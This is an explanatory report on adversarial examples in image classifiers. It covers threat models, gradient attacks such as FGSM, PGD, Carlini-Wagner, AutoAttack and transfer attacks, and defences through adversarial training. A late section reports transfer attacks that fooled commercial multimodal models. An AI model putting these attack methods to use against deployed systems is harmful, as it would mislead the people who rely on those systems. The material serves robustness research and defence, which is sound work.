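# Adversarial examples in image classifiers, and defences that control which errors a model makes

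## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it even though its true class has not changed. In this report, the inputs are images, and the classifier is usually a neural network that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers have known about the problem in deep networks since 2013. They have published dozens of defences, but the problem remains largely unsolved, even for small benchmark images.

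The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy of Google. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added a faint pattern of noise, computed from the network itself, and the label became "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two images look the same to a person. Each value in the picture changed by 0.007 on the network's input scale, roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture, so the altered panda existed only in the more precise numbers fed to the network.

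### What a classifier computes

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. Software commonly divides these by 255, so that the network receives a long list *x* of numbers between 0 and 1. From *x* the network computes one raw score for each of its *k* classes. These scores, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

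*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ))

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. In the panda example, "confidence" means that probability. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" as a typical output. A tiny change to the pixels slightly changes both probabilities, and most attacks use such slight changes to work out which pixel changes lead towards a wrong label.

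Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on an image. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy. If *y* is the true class, the loss is

*L* = −log *p*_y

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability a network gives the true class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for truck. The loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.357. A second network that gives 0.70 for cat, 0.01 for dog and 0.29 for truck has the same loss. Most people would call truck a stranger guess than dog, but minimising cross-entropy only lowers the total probability of the wrong classes, regardless of how that total is divided among them.

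### The perturbation budget

An attacker free to change anything could replace the cat with a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. The definition therefore needs a limit that keeps the true class the same. If δ is the list of changes, the network receives *x* + δ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size δ may have, and a norm is the rule for measuring that size. The two most common norms are L-infinity, which is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|, and L2, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

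A common limit on the change to an image is ε = 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, because values can't fall below 0. All the values may change at once. If all 3,072 values in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image change by the full 8 steps, the L2 length of the change is (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. Under an L2 limit of ε = 0.5, the attacker can change one value by 127 steps or change all 3,072 values by a little over 2 steps each.

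*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes the norm and the radius, or budget, in the definition. A claim of robustness therefore always applies to one norm and one budget. Some papers say so explicitly, such as *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), which makes no claim about attackers who exceed its stated L2 budget. A sensible budget also depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range, on handwritten digits, on the grounds that the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them after the change. A change of that size would be plainly visible in photographs.

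### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and any defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the model labels it anything other than "cat", while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model labels it as one particular class, such as "dog".

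Most research on defences assumes a white-box attacker because that is the harder test. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a stronger attacker can always imitate a weaker one. The convention was still in use in November 2026, when *VoteAlign* tested ways of detecting attacks on CLIP, a model that links images with text. Its threat model was untargeted, white-box and limited to 3/255 in the L-infinity norm.

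Two scores summarise a classifier under such rules. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly when nobody has tampered with them. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under attack. In principle the attacker solves

δ* = argmax *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

which means finding the permitted change that raises the loss most, and robust accuracy counts the images for which the label of *x* + δ* is still right. In practice nobody can solve this exactly for most networks; Gilmer and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general. Researchers report accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, and a weak attack makes a classifier look better than it is.

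Clean accuracy can be much higher than robust accuracy. One type of network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained got 0.94% of clean handwritten digits wrong. Under a quick one-step attack with ε = 0.25, the same type of network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Its clean accuracy was about 99%, and its robust accuracy was at most 10.6%, since a slower attack might have fooled it more often.

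### Where the idea came from

People were evading classifiers before deep learning. A timeline by Goodfellow (2016) begins with work on fooling spam filters in 2004. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) presented a general method in a 2013 conference paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (cited here by its later repost). They treated evasion as an optimisation problem, minimising the detector's score for a malicious file while staying within a maximum distance of the original. Following the gradient (the direction in which the score changes fastest) worked well enough against both simple linear classifiers and small neural networks. They applied the method to malware hidden in PDF files, where an attacker can add content but not easily remove it. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) reports that adding fewer than ten keywords could defeat the linear detector.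 Biggio and colleagues also tried the method on images. The software library *AdversariaLib* (2016) includes a version of that demonstration, in which the classifier labels a handwritten 3 as a 7 although it looks nothing like a 7.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded on every image they tried, and in one set of barely altered photographs, every image was classified as "ostrich". Random noise did far less damage. A network still classified 51% of digit images correctly when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read them, whereas adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. The harmful changes therefore lie in specific directions that random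 noise rarely matches. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples", which Goodfellow (2018) says he coined while helping to write it. He now prefers a wider definition, any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, but acknowledges that the field hasn't agreed on a definition. Benchmarks use a narrower one, in which the attacker makes a small change to a correctly classified image.

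### The test bed

Three image datasets recur throughout this research. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each in greyscale with 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including cats, dogs, airplanes and trucks. ImageNet has full-size photographs, and its usual version has 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog.

Researchers first test most defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10 with a fairly small network, in large part to limit computation. A strong attack runs the network many times for every image, and a defence that trains on attacked images must repeat the attack at each step of training. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that the slow search behind the 2013 results had made such training impractical. Small problems are also easy to state. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that attacks on language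 models are much harder to study, describes the image problem as well defined, with simple models, a clear goal, a limit such as 8/255 and test accuracy as the score. The paper still calls it a "toy" problem that the field has largely failed to solve.

The choice of dataset matters for any claim about which errors a model makes. A CIFAR-10 image has nine possible wrong labels, and most of them would be glaring mistakes. An ImageNet image has 999, including many that almost nobody would consider serious, such as the wrong breed of terrier.

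### How well the rules describe real attackers

The standard rules for adversarial examples generally match real attacks poorly. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small norm. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change to a given image, and could not find a convincing one. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture to evade detection, and their viewers do not mind. Spammers compose images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

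Norms are also only a rough measure of how different two pictures look to a person. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it changes most of the pixel values and counts as a large perturbation in any of the usual norms. Of two pictures at the same L2 distance from an original, one can look almost untouched and the other obviously spoiled.

Real attackers also rarely have the knowledge that the white-box setting assumes. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both access the model and submit inputs to it, while 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs, with or without access to the model. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, argue that actual attackers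 rely on simple tactics. Apruzzese reports that the team searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeated that there was still no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to escape detection.

There are exceptions. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. White-box access is a fair assumption there, because US voting standards bar manufacturers from keeping their specifications proprietary. A corrupt printer could also add faint noise to blank ballots. But the experiment exposed a weakness of norms, because the ranking of attacks changed between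 digital and printed images. L2 and L-infinity attacks worked best on the digital images. After the team printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples, the best attacks were L1 (which limits the sum of all the changes) or L2, depending on the model.

The argument for keeping the standard rules is that robustness under them can be measured and that a classifier's failure is informative. Rando and colleagues describe robustness within a norm as necessary but not sufficient. A classifier that calls a panda a gibbon after an invisible change is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom, but passing the test doesn't rule out other failures, such as misclassifying a cropped picture.

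### Errors of different kinds

Clean and robust accuracy count errors without saying what they are. A confusion matrix keeps that information: it has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Here is one with invented figures, for a classifier with three classes and 100 test images of each:

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 | 9 | 1 |
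| Dog | 12 | 87 | 1 |
| Truck | 1 | 2 | 97 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, 274 out of 300. A classifier that labelled ten cats as trucks and none as dogs could have the same accuracy. Researchers can make the same table for attacked images. The row is then the seed class (the true class of the attacked image), and the column is the target class (the wrong class the attack leads to).

Ordinary training does not control how errors are distributed among the cells off the diagonal. Here, an error-shaping objective means a training loss that controls which errors a model makes as well as how many. The term covers several separate lines of work. Some of these losses spread the wrong-class probability evenly, so that no rival class stands out on any given image. Others weight mistakes by their harm or severity. They may use a cost matrix, which assigns a penalty to mistaking each seed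 class for each target class, or a tree of categories in which cat is close to dog and far from truck. Others even out errors across classes, which in this table would mean raising the number of correctly classified dogs from 87 towards the 97 for trucks. A loss can also steer errors to a chosen class, such as a harmless one or one that triggers an alarm when predicted.

Any of these might make errors less harmful. It is less clear that they would also make errors harder to cause, but there is some reason to hope so. The predicted label changes when any wrong class's logit exceeds the true class's, so an untargeted attacker needs only one wrong class to overtake the true one. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.70 for cat and 0.29 for truck, the true class leads its nearest rival by ln(0.70/0.29), or 0.88 in logits. The lead is 1.25 if dog has 0.20 and truck has 0.10, and 1.54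 if both have 0.15. Cross-entropy is the same in all three cases. How far the pixels must move to close that gap also depends on how quickly the logits change with the pixels, which can't be determined from the probabilities for the unaltered image.

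## How do attacks find adversarial examples?

An attacker who has a network's weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient has one number for each pixel value, which measures how fast the loss changes as that value rises. Training uses nearly the same calculation to lower the loss by changing the weights, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

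### One step along the gradient

For a small change δ, the loss is roughly linear:

*L*(*x* + δ) ≈ *L*(*x*) + *g*₁δ₁ + *g*₂δ₂ + …

Here *g* is the gradient at the original image. An L-infinity budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when every δᵢ has its full size and the same sign as *g*ᵢ:

δ = ε · sign(*g*)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced and used to make the panda image. It requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

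FGSM works because many tiny changes add up. Take a classifier that computes a single linear score from the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, with weights that average 0.05 in absolute value. With ε = 0.1, FGSM shifts the score by 0.1 × 784 × 0.05 = 3.92. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, the odds change by a factor of about 50. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the typical shift is 0.14.

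For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst possible change within the budget. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested it on a linear model that classified 3s and 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate to 99%.

Deep networks are only roughly linear. Many consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces along straight lines from an image. A line in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than a line in a random direction. The gradient at the original image is therefore no longer accurate by the end of a full-size step, and an attacker does better to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

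### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard white-box attack. With an L-infinity budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
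3. Project the result back into the permitted region, which means clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the legal range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points, and count a success if any run changes the label.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

where Π is the projection. Take the red value of 120 from the earlier example, which must stay between 112 and 128, and let α be 2 of the 255 steps. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 127, then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It stays there until the gradient changes sign.

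PGD's extra steps help it find adversarial examples that FGSM misses. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images, then attacked it at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but reached similar losses, with no outliers. From this, they conjectured that no attack using gradients of the loss would find much better points than PGD does. The conjecture held up fairly well for their CIFAR-10 network, whose published version still had about 44% accuracy against the stronger attacks of 2019 and 2020. It held up poorly for many other networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable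 Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of the failures to two choices in ordinary PGD: a fixed step size and cross-entropy as the loss.

Auto-PGD, a replacement for standard projected gradient descent (PGD), adjusts the step size as it runs. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region, and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the point with the highest loss. The user chooses only the number of steps.

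### Other norms

PGD works with other norms if the step and the projection are adapted to them. Under an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks any change that exceeds the budget.

An L1 budget limits the sum of all the changes, so a budget of 4 lets an attacker turn four values from black to white or change hundreds slightly. Existing L1 attacks tend to concentrate on a few values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, reran three such attacks while also capping the change to any single value. In 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate and shrank the largest single change by a median of 80%. Results varied more for networks trained on attacked images, so no one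 cap suits every model.

The attack must apply the cap as part of the projection at every step. When the team instead clipped only the finished perturbation, the attack's success rate fell by up to 88 percentage points more, because the attack could not move the lost change elsewhere. On an ImageNet network, capping Auto-PGD at 4/255 raised its success rate from 63.5% to 67.25%. Every perturbation allowed under the cap was also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed some adversarial examples.

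### The smallest successful change

PGD fixes the budget and asks whether the label changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead looked, as Szegedy and colleagues had, for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class *t*. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + *c* · *f*(*x* + δ), with *f* = max(max over *i* ≠ *t* of *z*ᵢ − *z*ₜ, −κ)

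The term *f* compares the target's logit with the highest of the others. With κ = 0, it is positive until the target's logit matches the highest other logit and zero afterwards, when the attack only has to minimise the size of the change. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target's logit leads by κ, so the classifier makes the mistake with more confidence.

The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. If *c* is too small, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, while if it is too large, the attack succeeds with a bigger change than it needs. Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to choose *c* for each image, with 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps. They kept pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing each as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1) and optimising *w*, which can take any real value.

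They tried seven versions of *f* on MNIST. The version above succeeded on every image. An almost identical one, which compared probabilities instead of logits, succeeded on only 44% of images when the target class was random, because softmax flattens out when the network is confident. With one probability-based objective, the average gradient was about a millionth at the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of *c* works at both points.

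### Why the choice of loss matters

PGD with cross-entropy has the same weakness. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇*L* = Σ *p*ᵢ(∇*z*ᵢ − ∇*z*_y), summed over the wrong classes *i*

The attack raises all the wrong logits at once, weighting each by its class's current probability. If one wrong class is much more probable than the others, the attack mostly raises that class's logit. It raises the average of the wrong logits if all the wrong classes are equally probable. When the true class has a probability very close to 1, the probability *p*ᵢ of every wrong class is close to zero. The computer may then round the whole gradient to zero, which stops the attack.

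A network's designer can cause this by multiplying all the logits by a large number, which does not make the network more robust. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predicted labels do not change.

The margin loss, max over *i* ≠ *y* of *z*ᵢ − *z*_y, avoids softmax altogether. It is the lead of the best wrong class over the true one, and it turns positive exactly when the label changes. Its value still grows with the logits, however. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides out the scale:

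DLR = −(*z*_y − max over *i* ≠ *y* of *z*ᵢ) / (*z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎)

Here *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The table shows how multiplying a three-class network's logits by 100 affects each loss. The first class is the correct one.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100 | 0 after rounding | −200 | −0.5 |

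The choice of loss can greatly change how robust a network appears. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network from a 2019 defence, with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, which made the network seem almost perfectly robust. With a targeted form of the DLR loss, Auto-PGD lowered it to 41.16%. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy also became much more effective on this network once they divided its logits by a constant.

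Across 43 networks built to resist L-infinity attacks, average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching between two losses within one run made the attack stronger than using either alone, by an average of 1.05 percentage points for cross-entropy with the margin loss and 1.39 for cross-entropy with DLR.

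### One attack per wrong class

A targeted attack raises *z*ₜ − *z*_y for one chosen class *t* and ignores the other wrong classes. If the target is badly chosen, this is harder than causing any misclassification at all. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, the average L2 change was 1.94 for the easiest wrong class, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. But running a targeted attack for every wrong class often finds failures that an untargeted attack misses.

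A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose an attacker can change a picture of a cat only by a single number δ between −1 and 1. The dog logit minus the cat logit is δ − 1.2, and the truck logit minus the cat logit is −2δ − 1.2. An untargeted attack using the margin loss increases whichever difference is larger. If it starts above zero, the dog difference is larger, so the attack increases δ and gets stuck at 1, where the dog logit is still 0.2 below the cat logit. If it starts below zero, the truck difference is larger, so the attack decreases δ to −1, where the truck logit is 0.8 above the cat logit. Half of all random starts therefore fail, and two random starts have a 75% chance of at least one success, while an attack that targets truck succeeds from any start.

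Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, used an example of this kind to motivate MultiTargeted, which runs PGD at least once for each wrong class. They proved that if a network is exactly linear within the budget, one run per wrong class always finds the best attack. They also simulated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two starts found one 96.16% of the time. Its success rate was 100% when both wrong classes were within reach and 92.39% when only one was. In simulations with more classes, ordinary PGD also did worse when fewer wrong classes were within reach.

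That pattern matters for training objectives that control which errors a model makes. When a network is trained to rule out most confusions, an attack can reach few wrong classes, and an untargeted attack is then most likely to miss them. A low success rate for untargeted PGD is therefore weak evidence that such a network is robust.

The advantage of targeted attacks varies between real networks. Using equal computation, Gowal and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's team to 44.51% with ordinary PGD and 44.05% with MultiTargeted. On that team's MNIST network, which is much less linear around each image, ordinary PGD reduced accuracy slightly further than MultiTargeted, to 88.21% rather than 88.43%, because extra random starts helped more than extra targets. Croce and Hein found larger differences. Their targeted DLR attacks beat untargeted ones in 35 of 36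 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, and reduced one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 35.93%, compared with 48.41% for the untargeted attack. Part of this advantage may come from extra computation, since they ran nine targets against five untargeted starts.

Targeting all 999 wrong classes for an ImageNet picture would be slow, so in practice the attacker targets only the few with the highest logits. Two targets were enough to beat ordinary PGD on the three ImageNet networks that Gowal and colleagues tested.

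### How far away is the decision boundary?

The same linear approximation gives an estimate of how far an image is from being misclassified. Let *m* = *z*_y − *z*ᵢ be the true class's lead over a rival *i*, and let *g* now stand for the gradient of that lead. The label is about to change when *m* + *g* · δ = 0. By Hölder's inequality, the size of *g* · δ is at most ‖*g*‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, where the norm *q* is the "dual" of the norm *p*. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) uses this argument for a two-class model. The smallest change that closes the gap therefore has size

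*d* ≈ (*z*_y − *z*ᵢ) / ‖∇*z*_y − ∇*z*ᵢ‖_q

In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) give the formula for any pair of classes and build a training loss from it. L-infinity and L1 are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. So for a perturbation measured in L-infinity, the denominator is the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

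In the earlier example, a photograph of a cat had a probability of 0.70 for the true class. Its lead over the nearest rival was 0.88 when truck had 0.29, and 1.54 when dog and truck had 0.15 each. If the gradient of the lead has 784 entries of size 0.05, as in the digit example, its L1 norm is 39.2. The estimated distances are then 0.88/39.2, or about 5.7/255, and 1.54/39.2, or about 10/255. An attack with ε = 8/255 should therefore succeed in the first case and fail in the second, so spreading probability evenly across the wrong classes should protect this image, provided that the gradient stays the same.

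Neither high confidence nor a large gap between logits is evidence of robustness on its own. If training multiplies all the logits by 10, every gap becomes ten times larger, but so does every gradient, so the estimated distance stays the same. The true distance also stays the same, because the classifier still gives every image the same label. Only the probabilities change. In the evened-out case, the probability of cat rises from 0.70 to more than 0.999999.

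The formula also shows that a class other than the runner-up can have the nearest decision boundary. If dog's logit is 1 below the predicted class's and the gradient norm for that pair is 10, the distance is 0.1. If truck's logit is 2 below and the gradient norm for that pair is 40, the distance is only 0.05.

The gradient gives only an estimate of the distance to the boundary, because it changes as the image changes. Elsayed and colleagues describe computing the exact distance as intractable for deep networks. *DeepFool* (2015) improves the estimate by repeating it. It estimates the boundary of every class, steps to the nearest, and recalculates from the new point until the label changes. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) builds on this idea with the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which adds random restarts. Each restart begins closer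 to the original image than the best adversarial example found so far.

### AutoAttack

With so many choices of loss, step size and target, a defence's designers can easily pick an attack that happens to fail against their own network. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove the choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

| Component | What it looks for | Uses gradients? | Effort per image |
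|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong class within the budget | Yes | One run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | A chosen wrong class within the budget | Yes | 100 steps for each of nine targets |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class | Yes | 100 steps for each of nine targets |
| Square Attack | Any wrong class within the budget, by random search | No | 5,000 queries |

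An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks' results can differ widely because a network may resist one kind of attack but not another. On a CIFAR-10 network from a 2020 defence, FAB found no adversarial examples. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. Together, the four attacks reduced it to 18.50%. The defence's paper had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%.

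On 49 networks from recent papers, AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than published for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Targeted DLR was the most dependable of its four attacks, never more than 12 points behind the best, while cross-entropy was as much as 89 points behind. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. They do not claim it is the strongest possible attack, since a defence can still contain a mechanism that all four attacks handle badly.

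### Attacks without the weights

Square Attack needs only the network's output scores, so it also works as a black-box attack. It proposes random changes to the image and keeps those that move the scores closer to a wrong class. This takes thousands of queries per image.

A transfer attack may need no queries. The attacker makes an adversarial example on their own network and submits it to the target network, hoping that the two share a weakness. How well this works depends on how similar the networks are. Mądry and colleagues tested this on their CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 50.0% on seven-step PGD images made on the network itself, 64.2% on those made on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% on those made on a copy trained only on clean images.

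By 2026, transfer attacks worked on commercial systems that answer questions about pictures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used plain PGD on several public CLIP models, which turn an image into a list of numbers. The attack altered an image to move its list towards that of a target picture, mostly within a budget of 8/255. The team made 90 altered photographs of ten public figures, each meant to be identified as another figure, and showed them to four systems whose weights the attack never used. The systems failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the attacker's choice in 22% to 54%. Pictures containing prominent text were harder to attack, and the team raised the budget to 32/255 for a photograph of a medicine box.

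Newer systems have not been reliably safer. An attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded on 69.2% of attempts against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against the later Claude 4.7. In October 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reported an average success rate of 66.7% over three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The strongest earlier method reached about 45% on the same 1,000 pairs of images. These systems answer in free text, so the success rates depend on how the researchers judge an answer and are not comparable with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Some failures are clear, however. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude models, used through their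 ordinary browser interfaces, all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

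## How does adversarial training work, and how much does it help?

At each step of adversarial training, the trainer attacks the current network by perturbing the training images, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this method has raised robust accuracy from zero to roughly 75%. Closing the rest of the gap would probably take an enormous amount of compute, and some of it may be impossible to close.

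### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *f*_θ for the network, and E for the average over images and labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever images the attack produces. With common CIFAR-10 settings, one training step goes as follows:

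1. Take a batch of, say, 1,024 training images with their labels.
2. Perturb each image with ten steps of PGD, using a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights slightly to lower it.
5. Discard the perturbed images and attack the updated network with the next batch.

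Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the perturbation depends on the network's weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the perturbation is the true worst case. PGD only approximates the worst case, so a weak attack in step 2 trains the network on images that are easier to classify than the worst case.

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculated that an ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes through the network, while an adversarial step with a ten-step attack takes as much as 27. The attack accounts for 21 of those 27, and training takes nine times as much computation overall.

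Adversarial training greatly increases robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network from Mądry's team has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy.

### TRADES and MART

A network can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. It may misclassify the clean image, or it may classify the clean image correctly but have a decision boundary within ε of it. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and co-authors published in 2019, has a separate term for each:

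*L*_TRADES = −log *p*_y(*x*) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(*p*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* + δ))

The first term is cross-entropy on the clean image. In the second, KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. The attack searches for the perturbation that changes the network's output most, regardless of the label, and β sets how much weight that change gets in the loss.

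MART, which Yisen Wang and co-authors introduced soon afterwards, concentrates on images that the network already gets wrong. With *x′* for the attacked image, its loss is

*L*_MART = −log *p*_y(*x′*) − log(1 − max over *i* ≠ *y* of *p*ᵢ(*x′*)) + λ · (1 − *p*_y(*x*)) · KL(*p*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x′*))

The factor 1 − *p*_y(*x*) is close to zero when the network correctly classifies the clean image with high confidence, and close to one when it gives the true class almost no probability.

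Suppose a network gives a clean cat picture probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for truck, and an attack changes these to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is 0.208. With β = 5, the TRADES loss is 0.357 + 5 × 0.208, or 1.40. With λ = 5, the MART loss is 0.916 + 0.693 + 5 × 0.30 × 0.208, or 1.92.

MART's second term depends on how probability is divided among the wrong classes, which cross-entropy ignores. The term is 0.693 when dog has probability 0.50, but would fall to 0.357 if dog and truck had 0.30 each. MART therefore already mildly shapes which errors a model makes, because it penalises one likely wrong class more than two less likely ones.

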